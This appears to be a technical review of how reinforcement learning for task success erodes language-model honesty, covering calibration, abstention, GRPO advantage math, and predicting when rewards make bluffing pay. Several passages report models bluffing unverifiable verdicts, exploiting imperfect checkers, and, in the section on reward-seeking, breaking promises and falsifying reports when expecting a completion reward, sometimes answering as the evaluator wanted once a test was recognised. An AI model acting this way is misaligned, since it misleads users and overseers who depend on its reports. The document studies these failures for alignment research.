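# When training for honesty and training for task success pull in opposite directions

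## Task success, honesty and how one training run combines them

Language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the task reward, is usually 1 when a checker (such as a test suite or a reference answer) accepts the output and 0 when it does not. Training on this reward makes models better at the task, but it also tends to make them overconfident and slower to admit ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training for reasoning reduced models' ability to withhold an answer by 24% on average. Developers can add a second training signal for honesty, but the model sometimes then solves fewer problems.

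Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. If it guesses, it scores 0.4 points on average. If it writes "I don't know", it scores 0. Claiming to be completely certain doesn't change the guess's score, because the checker looks only at the answer, so a fully confident guess still scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when answers score 1 or 0 and abstaining always scores 0, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

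The reward fails in two ways here. It scores "I don't know" below a guess, so it trains the model not to abstain. It also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so an answer gets the same reward whether the model says it is "certain" or "40% sure". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) blames this kind of reward for overconfident guessing in general, but the reward explains the missing abstentions better than the inflated confidence, which must have another cause.

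### Four honesty objectives

An honesty objective is any training signal that encourages a model to report truthfully about itself. The best-studied kind trains for calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model reports a confidence of 0.9, roughly nine in ten of those answers are right (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*).

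Checking calibration requires a measure of the model's confidence, and researchers have several. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists the probability a model assigns to its own tokens (the word pieces it writes in), the agreement among several sampled answers, and a number the model writes beside its answer. That number is called stated confidence, and it is the measure a user sees. The choice of measure matters because task training directly raises the token probabilities of rewarded answers but affects the written number only through side effects.

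Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge, and coverage is the share of questions the model answers. A model that says "I don't know" to every question abstains whenever it should but is useless, so *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) measures both the abstention rate on questions the model should decline and the over-abstention rate on questions it should answer.

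Admitting failure is more about what a model did than what it knows. A model under pressure to pass tests may write a function that passes them without doing the job, and honesty then means reporting the shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) announced an early proof of concept for training models to make such admissions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the model writes a second output, the confession, which earns reward only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward its original answer earned.

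Refusing a harmful request is different from all of these. The distinction needs care because much of the evidence on one remedy, gradient projection, comes from safety refusals. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does use the single word "abstention" for every case, whether the grounds are the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Examples from Itai and colleagues show how different these cases are. A model cannot say when the film *Casino Royale* came out without knowing which film of that name the user means. It cannot name the author of a novel that does not exist. It could write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, but should not.

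Knowledge refusals and safety refusals partly share machinery inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared internal activations in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The shift from answering to refusing pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal (cosine similarity 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical). But a classifier trained to detect safety refusals was 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, against 50% for guessing. Results on safety refusal are therefore suggestive for abstention at best. The study also measured only activations, and training gradients may overlap more or less than activations do.

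### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A policy-gradient method needs no example of a good answer. It samples outputs from the model and scores them. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model produces output y to prompt x. The direction that raises this probability fastest is ∇log π(y|x), and the algorithm weights that direction by how good the output was. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R does not change the expected update, because

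E[(R − b) ∇log π(y|x)] = ∇E[R]

for any b that does not depend on the output. A good baseline only reduces noise.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes as its baseline the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. With eight answers to the 40% question, a step goes like this:

1. The model writes a rollout group of eight answers. Say three are right and five are wrong.
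2. The checker assigns rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.375.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average. Each right answer now has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. This is the mean-centred form.
4. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. With k right answers out of G this is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, here √15/8 ≈ 0.484, and the advantages become +1.29 and −0.77.
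5. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the parameters move accordingly.

If one of the five failures is "I don't know", its advantage is −0.375, the same as a false answer's, so training discourages it just as strongly. The three right answers get +0.625 each, whether they came with "certain" or "40% sure".

As safeguards, clipping limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the model drifts. That argument addresses whether the reward stays reliable, but not whether the model loses any good calibration it started with.

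The division by σ is more contentious. It changes how much each question counts:

| Right answers out of 8 | σ | Mean-centred advantage (right / wrong) | Divided by σ (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | no update | no update |

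Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the full update for 1-or-0 rewards. It is the average gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by σ if the algorithm divides by σ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards) and by σ² if it does not. Division gives very hard and very easy questions relatively more weight, which is why *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removes it. With or without division, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known solve rates.

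### Scoring confidence

For example, a model might state a confidence of 0.9 on ten answers, six of which are right, and 0.3 on another ten, four of which are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. Suppose there are two bins of equal size, one with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.9, the other with accuracy 0.4 and confidence 0.3. ECE is then ½ × |0.6 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.20. Positive calibration error (PCE) counts only the overconfident bins, which here gives 0.15. Ma and colleagues report PCE as well because ECE can fall during training just because accuracy rises. However, PCE adds no information when every bin is overconfident, because it then equals ECE.

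AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, the right answer has higher confidence in 36 of the 100 right-wrong pairs and ties in 48, so AUROC is 0.60. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the example it is 0.29.

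Suppose the model instead wrote 0.5 every time. Half its answers are right, so its ECE would be a perfect 0, and its Brier score would improve to 0.25. But AUROC would drop to 0.5 and a user could no longer tell which answers to trust, which an audit using only ECE would miss.

The Brier score is useful in training because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. If the true chance is p and the model states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). On the 40% question, stating 1 gives an expected score of 0.60, and stating 0.4 gives 0.24. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value on the same question is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is lowest when the model states 0.

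GRPO can favour overconfident answers even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses a model that predicts uncertain events, where all answers in a group face the same outcome. Subtracting the group's mean reward keeps the advantages proportional to the true ones on average, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards biases them. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, one answer in a group of two states 0.9 and the other 0.5, and the reward is the negative squared error. After the mean is subtracted, the advantage of the "0.9" answer is +0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it does not. The average is −0.04, so training correctly discourages that answer. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two values to +1 and −1, which average +0.2, so training now favours the overconfident answer. The analysis does not carry over directly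 to mathematics problems, where each sampled answer is separately right or wrong.

### Two objectives in one run

The obvious way to train for both honesty and task success is to weight each reward, add them, and have GRPO compute advantages from the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation, σ, can then give different totals the same advantage. Suppose one of two answers earns nothing. The other gets the same advantage whether it earns a point for one objective or a point for each of two. Subtracting the mean without dividing by σ keeps these two cases apart, with advantages of +0.5 and +1. In the paper's tool-use, mathematics and code experiments, weights also did not always act as intended when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. This could be a problem when honesty training rewards "I don't know", which is about as easy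 to produce as any output.

Adding the two rewards can also produce an update from groups where the task reward alone would give none. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they get the same task reward, but if they state different confidences, their Brier scores differ and the honesty term alone determines the update. Dividing by σ scales even tiny differences up to the same size as large ones.

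An objective's gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the objective rises as that parameter increases. The inner product of two gradients, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, predicts how a small step for one objective affects the other. A step along the task gradient with step size η changes the honesty objective by about η times the inner product. Gradient conflict occurs when the inner product is negative, so that a small step along either gradient sets the other objective back.

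Two objectives conflict when their gradients have a negative inner product, but a single step can still improve both. Suppose a model has two parameters, a task gradient of (3, 1) and an honesty gradient of (−1, 2). The inner product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the gradients conflict. Yet a small step of η(2, 3), along their sum, improves the task objective by about 9η and honesty by about 4η. A real trade-off begins only at the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where neither objective can improve without making the other worse. At such a point in the interior of parameter space, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, unless one of them is zero. Ma and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that accuracy and calibration gradients conflict in an overconfident model, but a negative inner product does not show that a training run has reached the front.

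### Three causes of a trade-off

Sometimes the reward favors dishonesty, as with the 40% question. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a sharper case, in which a model must judge whether a Python function is correct. A test can confirm "buggy" if the model supplies a counterexample, but no test can confirm "correct", so that verdict receives its reward b unchecked. If counterexamples earn r and succeed at rate p, bluffing has the higher expected reward, to a first approximation, when b exceeds pr. The task gradient then pushes the model toward bluffing, and the remedy is to change the reward. If each wrong answer loses a point, the 40% guess averages −0.2, and "I don't know" becomes the better choice.

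The gradients can also interfere in shared parameters. In the same experiments, updates on correct programs reinforced the verdict "correct", as they should, but also made the model more likely to give that verdict on buggy ones. In runs where the payoff only just favoured honesty, the model first moved towards bluffing and recovered later. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained on buggy programs alone, honesty rose from the start, though they tried this only once. Projection, separate outputs and separate training phases are all meant to address this kind of interference.

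The remaining possibility is that honesty and task success trade off even in the best achievable outcomes. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of a hundred questions correctly. If it answers them all, it gets 40 right and 60 wrong on average, and if it abstains on all of them, it gets none right and none wrong. Unless it can distinguish the questions it will get right from the others, no training method can remove the wrong answers and keep all the right ones, so someone has to decide how many errors a right answer is worth.

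Training for calibration need not conflict with training for task success, at least in principle. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the correctness reward. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct and the model truthfully reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the policy with the highest expected reward gives the most likely answer and reports its confidence truthfully. Their proof assumes the model can choose its answer and confidence freely, which a real network can't quite do after finite training. If accuracy drops under such a reward, interference or undertraining is a more likely cause than an unavoidable tradeoff.

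The remedy therefore depends on the cause. Projection will not fix a reward that favors bluffing, and once a run is on the Pareto front, changing the reward weights only trades one goal for the other. This arithmetic holds for models of any size, but the experiments mostly used open models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics, code and question answering. How often each cause occurs in larger models with many more rewards is much less certain.

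## Measuring what task-only training does to honesty

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know whether task training has made the model less honest, and in what way. To find out, the developer does a baseline run with the task reward alone, saving copies of the model (checkpoints) before training, several times during it and at the end. Each checkpoint answers the same questions under the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit. Some questions should come from the training domain, some from other domains, and some should have no answer, so that the right response is to abstain. The developer records accuracy, confidence, calibration and abstention for each group of questions.

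Testing checkpoints from the middle of a run can reveal harm that a before-and-after comparison would miss. Some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models moved towards bluffing and later recovered. The limit on reasoning length also matters because longer reasoning can itself change abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised that limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one test set and got worse on another.

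### How confidence changes

Outside the training domain, accuracy often barely moves, so a change in calibration there has to come from the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding it only for correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, asking for a confidence number with each answer.

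| Test questions | Checkpoint | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | after training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | after training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

ECE improved on HotpotQA and worsened elsewhere, but the trained model's stated confidence looks the same in both places. Its ECE equals its error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), as happens when a model states a confidence near 1 on every answer. ECE therefore fell on HotpotQA only because more answers were right. The stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The model still had some information about its own accuracy, since the average probability of its answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. Token probabilities are therefore worth recording along with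 stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues tracked token-based confidence while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In the text, they attribute these figures to AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, but the PCE values match the paper's averages over five test sets. Over those sets, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. PCE can never be larger than ECE, so the reported PCE and ECE values are inconsistent. The rise in mean confidence is therefore better evidence than the size of the rise in PCE.

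Other measurements of the same model were mixed, so whether task training "ruins calibration" depends on the measure and the task. When the model wrote its confidence as a number, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363. AUROC on the mathematics sets fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. But after GRPO training on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three code test sets.

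The task reward does not depend on confidence, so the rise still needs explaining. Ma and colleagues argue that, unless training also rewards variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer. But their own proof shows that any mixture of correct answers earns the same maximum reward, so the task reward allows this collapse without requiring it.

Some of the overconfidence may simply have been there from the start. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They used Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on common-sense multiple-choice questions and on judging whether prompts were safe. Confidence was the probability of the token that states the choice. These are the 8-billion-parameter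 model's results on CommonsenseQA, one of the two training sets:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| After GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set, including the six that used test sets outside the training data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it further every time. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's improvement to higher accuracy, because the GRPO-trained models' confidences stayed clustered near 1.

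They argue that this happened because GRPO had no calibrated answers to reinforce. They sampled 64 answers per question from the models before training, and in 95% to almost 100% of them, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.99, whether or not the choice was right. To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different choice on another question. The model switched its choice in 92 to 100% of cases and was again almost certain. They conclude that the choice token reflects only the conclusion of the reasoning, not the model's uncertainty about it.

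This can't be the whole story. Even if the models had produced some hesitant choices, a reward of 1 or 0 would not have favoured them. The comparison also mixes two differences, because the GRPO models reasoned before choosing and the fine-tuned models did not. (Supervised fine-tuning can do harm of its own, which a later section covers.)

The training algorithm can also add overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect of dividing by σ, described in the previous section, on a real model. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell, and rewarded it with a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Even so, standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. Without the division, the ECE was 0.04, at nearly the same accuracy (68% against 67%). Two other policy-gradient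 methods that do not divide by σ also reached 0.04. A baseline run should therefore compute advantages exactly as the planned honesty run will. Otherwise, the developer may mistake an effect of the division for an effect of the honesty objective.

### How abstention changes

The evidence on abstention is more uniform. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO, an older policy-gradient method than GRPO, so any harm they found is not limited to GRPO. Their test problems included 600 word problems that have no solution, and the prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of these problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 0 or 1%. Abstention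 also fell outside mathematics. On 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, the trained models abstained 1 to 16% of the time.

Two details limit what these rates show. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer box, so a response that explained what information was missing would have counted as a failure. The models also rarely abstained to begin with, so their abstention rates could not fall much.

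Kirichenko and colleagues' test of Tülu 3 gives more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than the 24% average fall they report, which comes from two models trained on written-out reasoning. Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning with checked answers. Abstention on questions that called for it improved through the first two stages in most categories and fell after the third. Versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters gave consistent results. Since each stage continues from the one before, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, although that stage also trained the model to follow checkable instructions.

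A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The judge normally read only the final answer. When it also read the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even where the tested model went on to give a definite answer. A report on abstention should therefore state which text the judge read.

### When the model expects a reward for honesty

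All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this holds for OpenAI's o3, a much larger system than the open models above. They took checkpoints from early and late in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

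The method changes what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs:

1. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
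3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needs that tool to finish.
4. They counted broken promises over about 300 attempts.

| What the model learned about its grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards task completion | 40% broken | 87% broken |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% broken | 9% broken |

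Over the training run, promise-keeping rose from 76% to 91% in models that expected a reward for honesty, but fell from 60% to 13% in models that expected a reward for finishing the task. To a developer who tested only the first group, training would seem to have made the model more honest. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap between the two groups was also small early in training and large late.

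Late checkpoints might just absorb documents better, so Højmark and colleagues checked this with harmless preferences about coding style. Over 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint sided with the grader against users or leadership more than the early one did, while choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents is therefore an unlikely explanation. Still, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on documents may alter a model in other ways. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

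A high honesty score is therefore weak evidence when the model can detect that the test rewards honesty, because a model optimizing for a good grade would score as well as an honest one. A low score under the same conditions is more informative, because the model had an incentive to do better. The problem is most serious when a model is trained on an honesty objective and then tested with a similar prompt. Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and false reports, not calibration, so it is an open question whether stated confidence shifts in the same way. It plausibly could. For example, a model might write modest numbers in a confidence field and stay just as assertive in ordinary prose.

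A partial safeguard is to include tasks that the model can't succeed at if it is honest, using prompts that don't mention honesty or grading. Telling the model what the grader wants is less reliable, because some models in the study recognised such statements as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

### Measurement traps

Like ECE, the Brier score improves when accuracy does. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, it improved from 0.53 to 0.37 even though the stated confidence had become useless. AUROC does not rise just because more answers are right. The mean confidence on wrong answers is another simple check, although the questions a model still gets wrong after training tend to be harder ones.

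A low error rate can also mislead if the model achieves it by abstaining. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models answer using retrieved documents, includes a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the share of all answerable questions it got right fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The base model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned model declined. A later section discusses how training can avoid this collapse.

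Asking a model to state its confidence can also lower its accuracy. Ma and colleagues' GRPO model solved 60.4% of the mathematics problems under the ordinary prompt and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. The starting model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 49.0% to 46.4%. If a developer compares a task-only run under the ordinary prompt with an honesty run that asks for confidence, about three points of the apparent drop in accuracy from honesty training may be due to the prompt.

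Small test sets also make these effects hard to measure. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. At 40% accuracy, the 95% margin of error from the choice of problems alone is about 18 points either way. Sampling each problem several times reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from having so few problems. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2024, accuracy was 40.0% without a calibration term in the reward and 32.8% with one, a difference of about two problems.

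Small samples distort calibration scores even more. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 30 problems once each, with its confidences spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin then holds three answers, and chance alone produces an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.19.

Finally, Fan and colleagues observe that when models write their confidence as text, they use only a handful of distinct numbers in practice. When this happens, most ECE bins are empty and AUROC depends heavily on ties. A plot of the confidence values makes the problem easy to see.

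### A minimum reporting set

For answerable questions, it is best to start by counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses these outcomes and also reports accuracy among the questions the model answered. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 40 has 40% accuracy, 60% coverage and 67% accuracy among answered questions. Any one of these figures alone could make the model look much better or worse than it is.

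The following set applies to every checkpoint, on questions both inside and outside the training domain:

| Report | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without a request for confidence | Number of questions, samples per question, margin of error |
| Correct, wrong and abstained shares on answerable questions | Coverage and accuracy among answered questions |
| Abstention rate on questions without an answer | How the scorer recognises an abstention, and whether it reads the reasoning |
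| Mean confidence, overall and on wrong answers | Stated and token-based values separately, with their distributions |
| ECE, Brier score and AUROC | Number of bins |
| Honesty on tasks where it costs success | Whether the prompt mentions honesty or grading |
| Training set-up | Reward, algorithm, and whether advantages are divided by σ |

Task-only training has done harm that needs a remedy if any of these changes exceeds the margin of error: confidence on wrong answers rises, AUROC falls, the model abstains less often on unanswerable questions, or it becomes less honest when honesty means failing the task. A change in ECE alone is not enough to show whether training has done such harm.

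## Predicting when the reward makes bluffing pay

A baseline run shows the damage only after the developer has paid for the run. Bottman and Oblomkov predict one kind of damage before the run, using the reward and a measurement of the starting model. They study rewards that give credit for a claim no checker can confirm, such as the verdict "correct" in the code-judging task described earlier. Without that credit, the model would have no reason to give the verdict even when a program works.

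That reward makes bluffing possible. When the tests miss a program's bug, answering "correct" always earns a reward of b. The honest attempt, answering "buggy" with a counterexample, earns r if the counterexample works and nothing if it fails.

### Weighing a bluff against an attempt

Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. Take a GRPO rollout group of n answers to one buggy program, k of them bluffs. Each bluff earns b and each attempt earns pr on average, so the group's expected mean reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this mean gives the expected advantages:

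bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

When a group contains both kinds of answer, the signs depend only on whether b is larger than pr. The number of bluffs changes only the size of the push. This gives the baseline rule that honesty survives when pr/b is greater than 1.

Suppose p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, so that pr/b = 0.875. In a group of eight with two bluffs, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.075 and each attempt has one of −0.025. Training therefore makes bluffs more common, even though a successful attempt earns more than a bluff. This stops only if p rises to b/r = 0.8 while the model is still making attempts.

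Measuring p takes little compute. The developer samples answers from the starting model on fresh buggy programs and, leaving out the bluffs, calculates the share of its counterexamples that work. If the tests catch some false "correct" verdicts, the average reward for bluffing is lower. For example, it is b/2 if they catch half.

A closely related rule appears in earlier work on unreliable checkers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that under GRPO with rewards of 1 or 0, accuracy rises if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if it accepts wrong ones more often. They confirmed this by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python.

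The reward curve will not reveal such a failure. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against a fixed, imperfect checker raised the share of outputs the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

### Seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on three tasks. The main one uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model reads some facts and if-then rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. It can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either answer. To imitate code review, "derivable" without a valid proof still gets a reward of b = 0.6, so "derivable" corresponds to "correct" in code review.

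The second task uses short Python functions, half of them working and half with a single change that introduces a bug. The reward gives b = 0.3 for "correct" on any program. The third task is grade-school mathematics, where "I don't know" gets the guaranteed reward and giving an answer counts as the attempt. On this task, a collapsed model falsely says it doesn't know.

These tasks give seven conditions: four in Datalog (proofs two or three levels deep, each with and without earlier training that raised p), two code models and one mathematics model. The researchers varied the penalty for wrong answers in the mathematics condition and r/b in the others. A run "survives" if the model gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at its last evaluation, and "collapses" if it does so on at most 20%.

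| Condition | p before training | pr/b at which every run collapsed | pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after training that raised p | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after training that raised p | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
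| Grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The two columns give the nearest such ratios on either side of the threshold. No run above 1 ended in collapse, and the prediction needed no fitted constant. But the code results locate the threshold only loosely. At pr/b = 1.25, the Qwen coder fell to 0% honest verdicts and had recovered to only 39% when training stopped at step 100. The run would have looked like a collapse if it had been stopped at step 40.

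The best evidence that p matters comes from the three-level Datalog task. With the same payoffs, none of three runs survived when p started at 0.66 (pr/b = 0.92), but all three survived when earlier training had raised p to 0.77 (pr/b = 1.07). That training also settled the model's verdicts on derivable goals, which helps for a separate reason explained below.

### The checker against a lottery

Two conditions have survivors even where pr/b starts below 1, because p can change during training. A checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model gets better at them and p rises. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which honesty recovers if p passes b/r before bluffs replace the attempts.

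To test the explanation, they replaced the checker with a random reward. When the model gave the honest verdict on an underivable goal, it received r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not its attempt was valid. The two rewards were equal on average at the start of training, but the random reward did not increase as the model improved.

On two-level Datalog at pr/b = 0.95, the share of honest verdicts in all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. Their success rate on fresh problems had risen from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, enough to bring the current pr/b above 1. All four lottery runs ended with 0% or 1% honest verdicts. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, honesty survived in five runs with the checker, ended at an intermediate level in two and collapsed in two. It collapsed in all nine lottery runs.

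A rising success rate could mean only that the model had stopped attempting hard problems. To check this, the researchers compared the later attempts with the starting model's success on the same problems. Of a 12-point rise, about 1 point came from attempting easier problems and about 11 from improvement. Comparing success rates directly between the checker and lottery runs gives weaker evidence, because below the threshold the lottery runs soon make too few attempts to measure well.

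The checker helps only near the threshold. At pr/b = 0.80, the two-level model collapsed with both seeds (random starting settings), and at 0.93 it survived with one of the two. A run like the worked example, at 0.875, would probably collapse.

The researchers also built a simulation of the race and recorded its forecast for three-level Datalog at 0.92 before those runs finished. The simulation gave each run with the checker a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none survived. It also forecast that these runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs, and every one did from step 60 onwards. The second result is stronger evidence for the simulation, because the baseline rule also predicts the first.

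### Why honesty can fall first

So far the calculation covers only buggy programs. On working programs, "correct" earns b and "buggy" earns nothing. This trains the model to say "correct" more often, and some of that tendency carries over to buggy programs.

This push can easily be the larger one. If r is raised to 1.4 in the worked example, an attempt on a buggy program earns 0.98 on average, 0.18 more than a bluff. On a working program, "correct" earns 0.8 more than "buggy". If the model is equally undecided about both kinds of program and updates on one kind carry over fully to the other, it moves towards "correct" on both, even though pr/b is 1.225.

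Bottman and Oblomkov express this as a correction κ to the rule. To a first approximation, a GRPO step makes the model more honest on buggy programs exactly when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_working × c)/(W_buggy × b).

The terms are as follows:

- W is a sum over programs of h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers "buggy". A program adds 0.25 when the model is evenly split and 0 when it always gives the same verdict.
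- p̃ is the success rate weighted by h(1 − h), so it counts mainly the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.
- c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a working program. In the code task, c = b.
- s measures how far updates carry over. It is the average inner product between the verdict gradients of a working and a buggy program, divided by the average for two buggy programs.

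For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and W_working/W_buggy was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the plain success rate p, both code models needed a ratio of about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

But κ shrinks during training. The model soon calls nearly all working programs correct, so their rollout groups contain only one verdict and produce no further push. When the ratio is between 1 and 1 + κ, a run therefore moves towards bluffing and later turns back, provided it is still making attempts. On two-level Datalog at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to 94–98%.

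The equation predicts the direction of a single step better than it predicts when honesty will start to rise during a run. The rise came 4 to 8 steps later than predicted, even when the calculation included the optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward.

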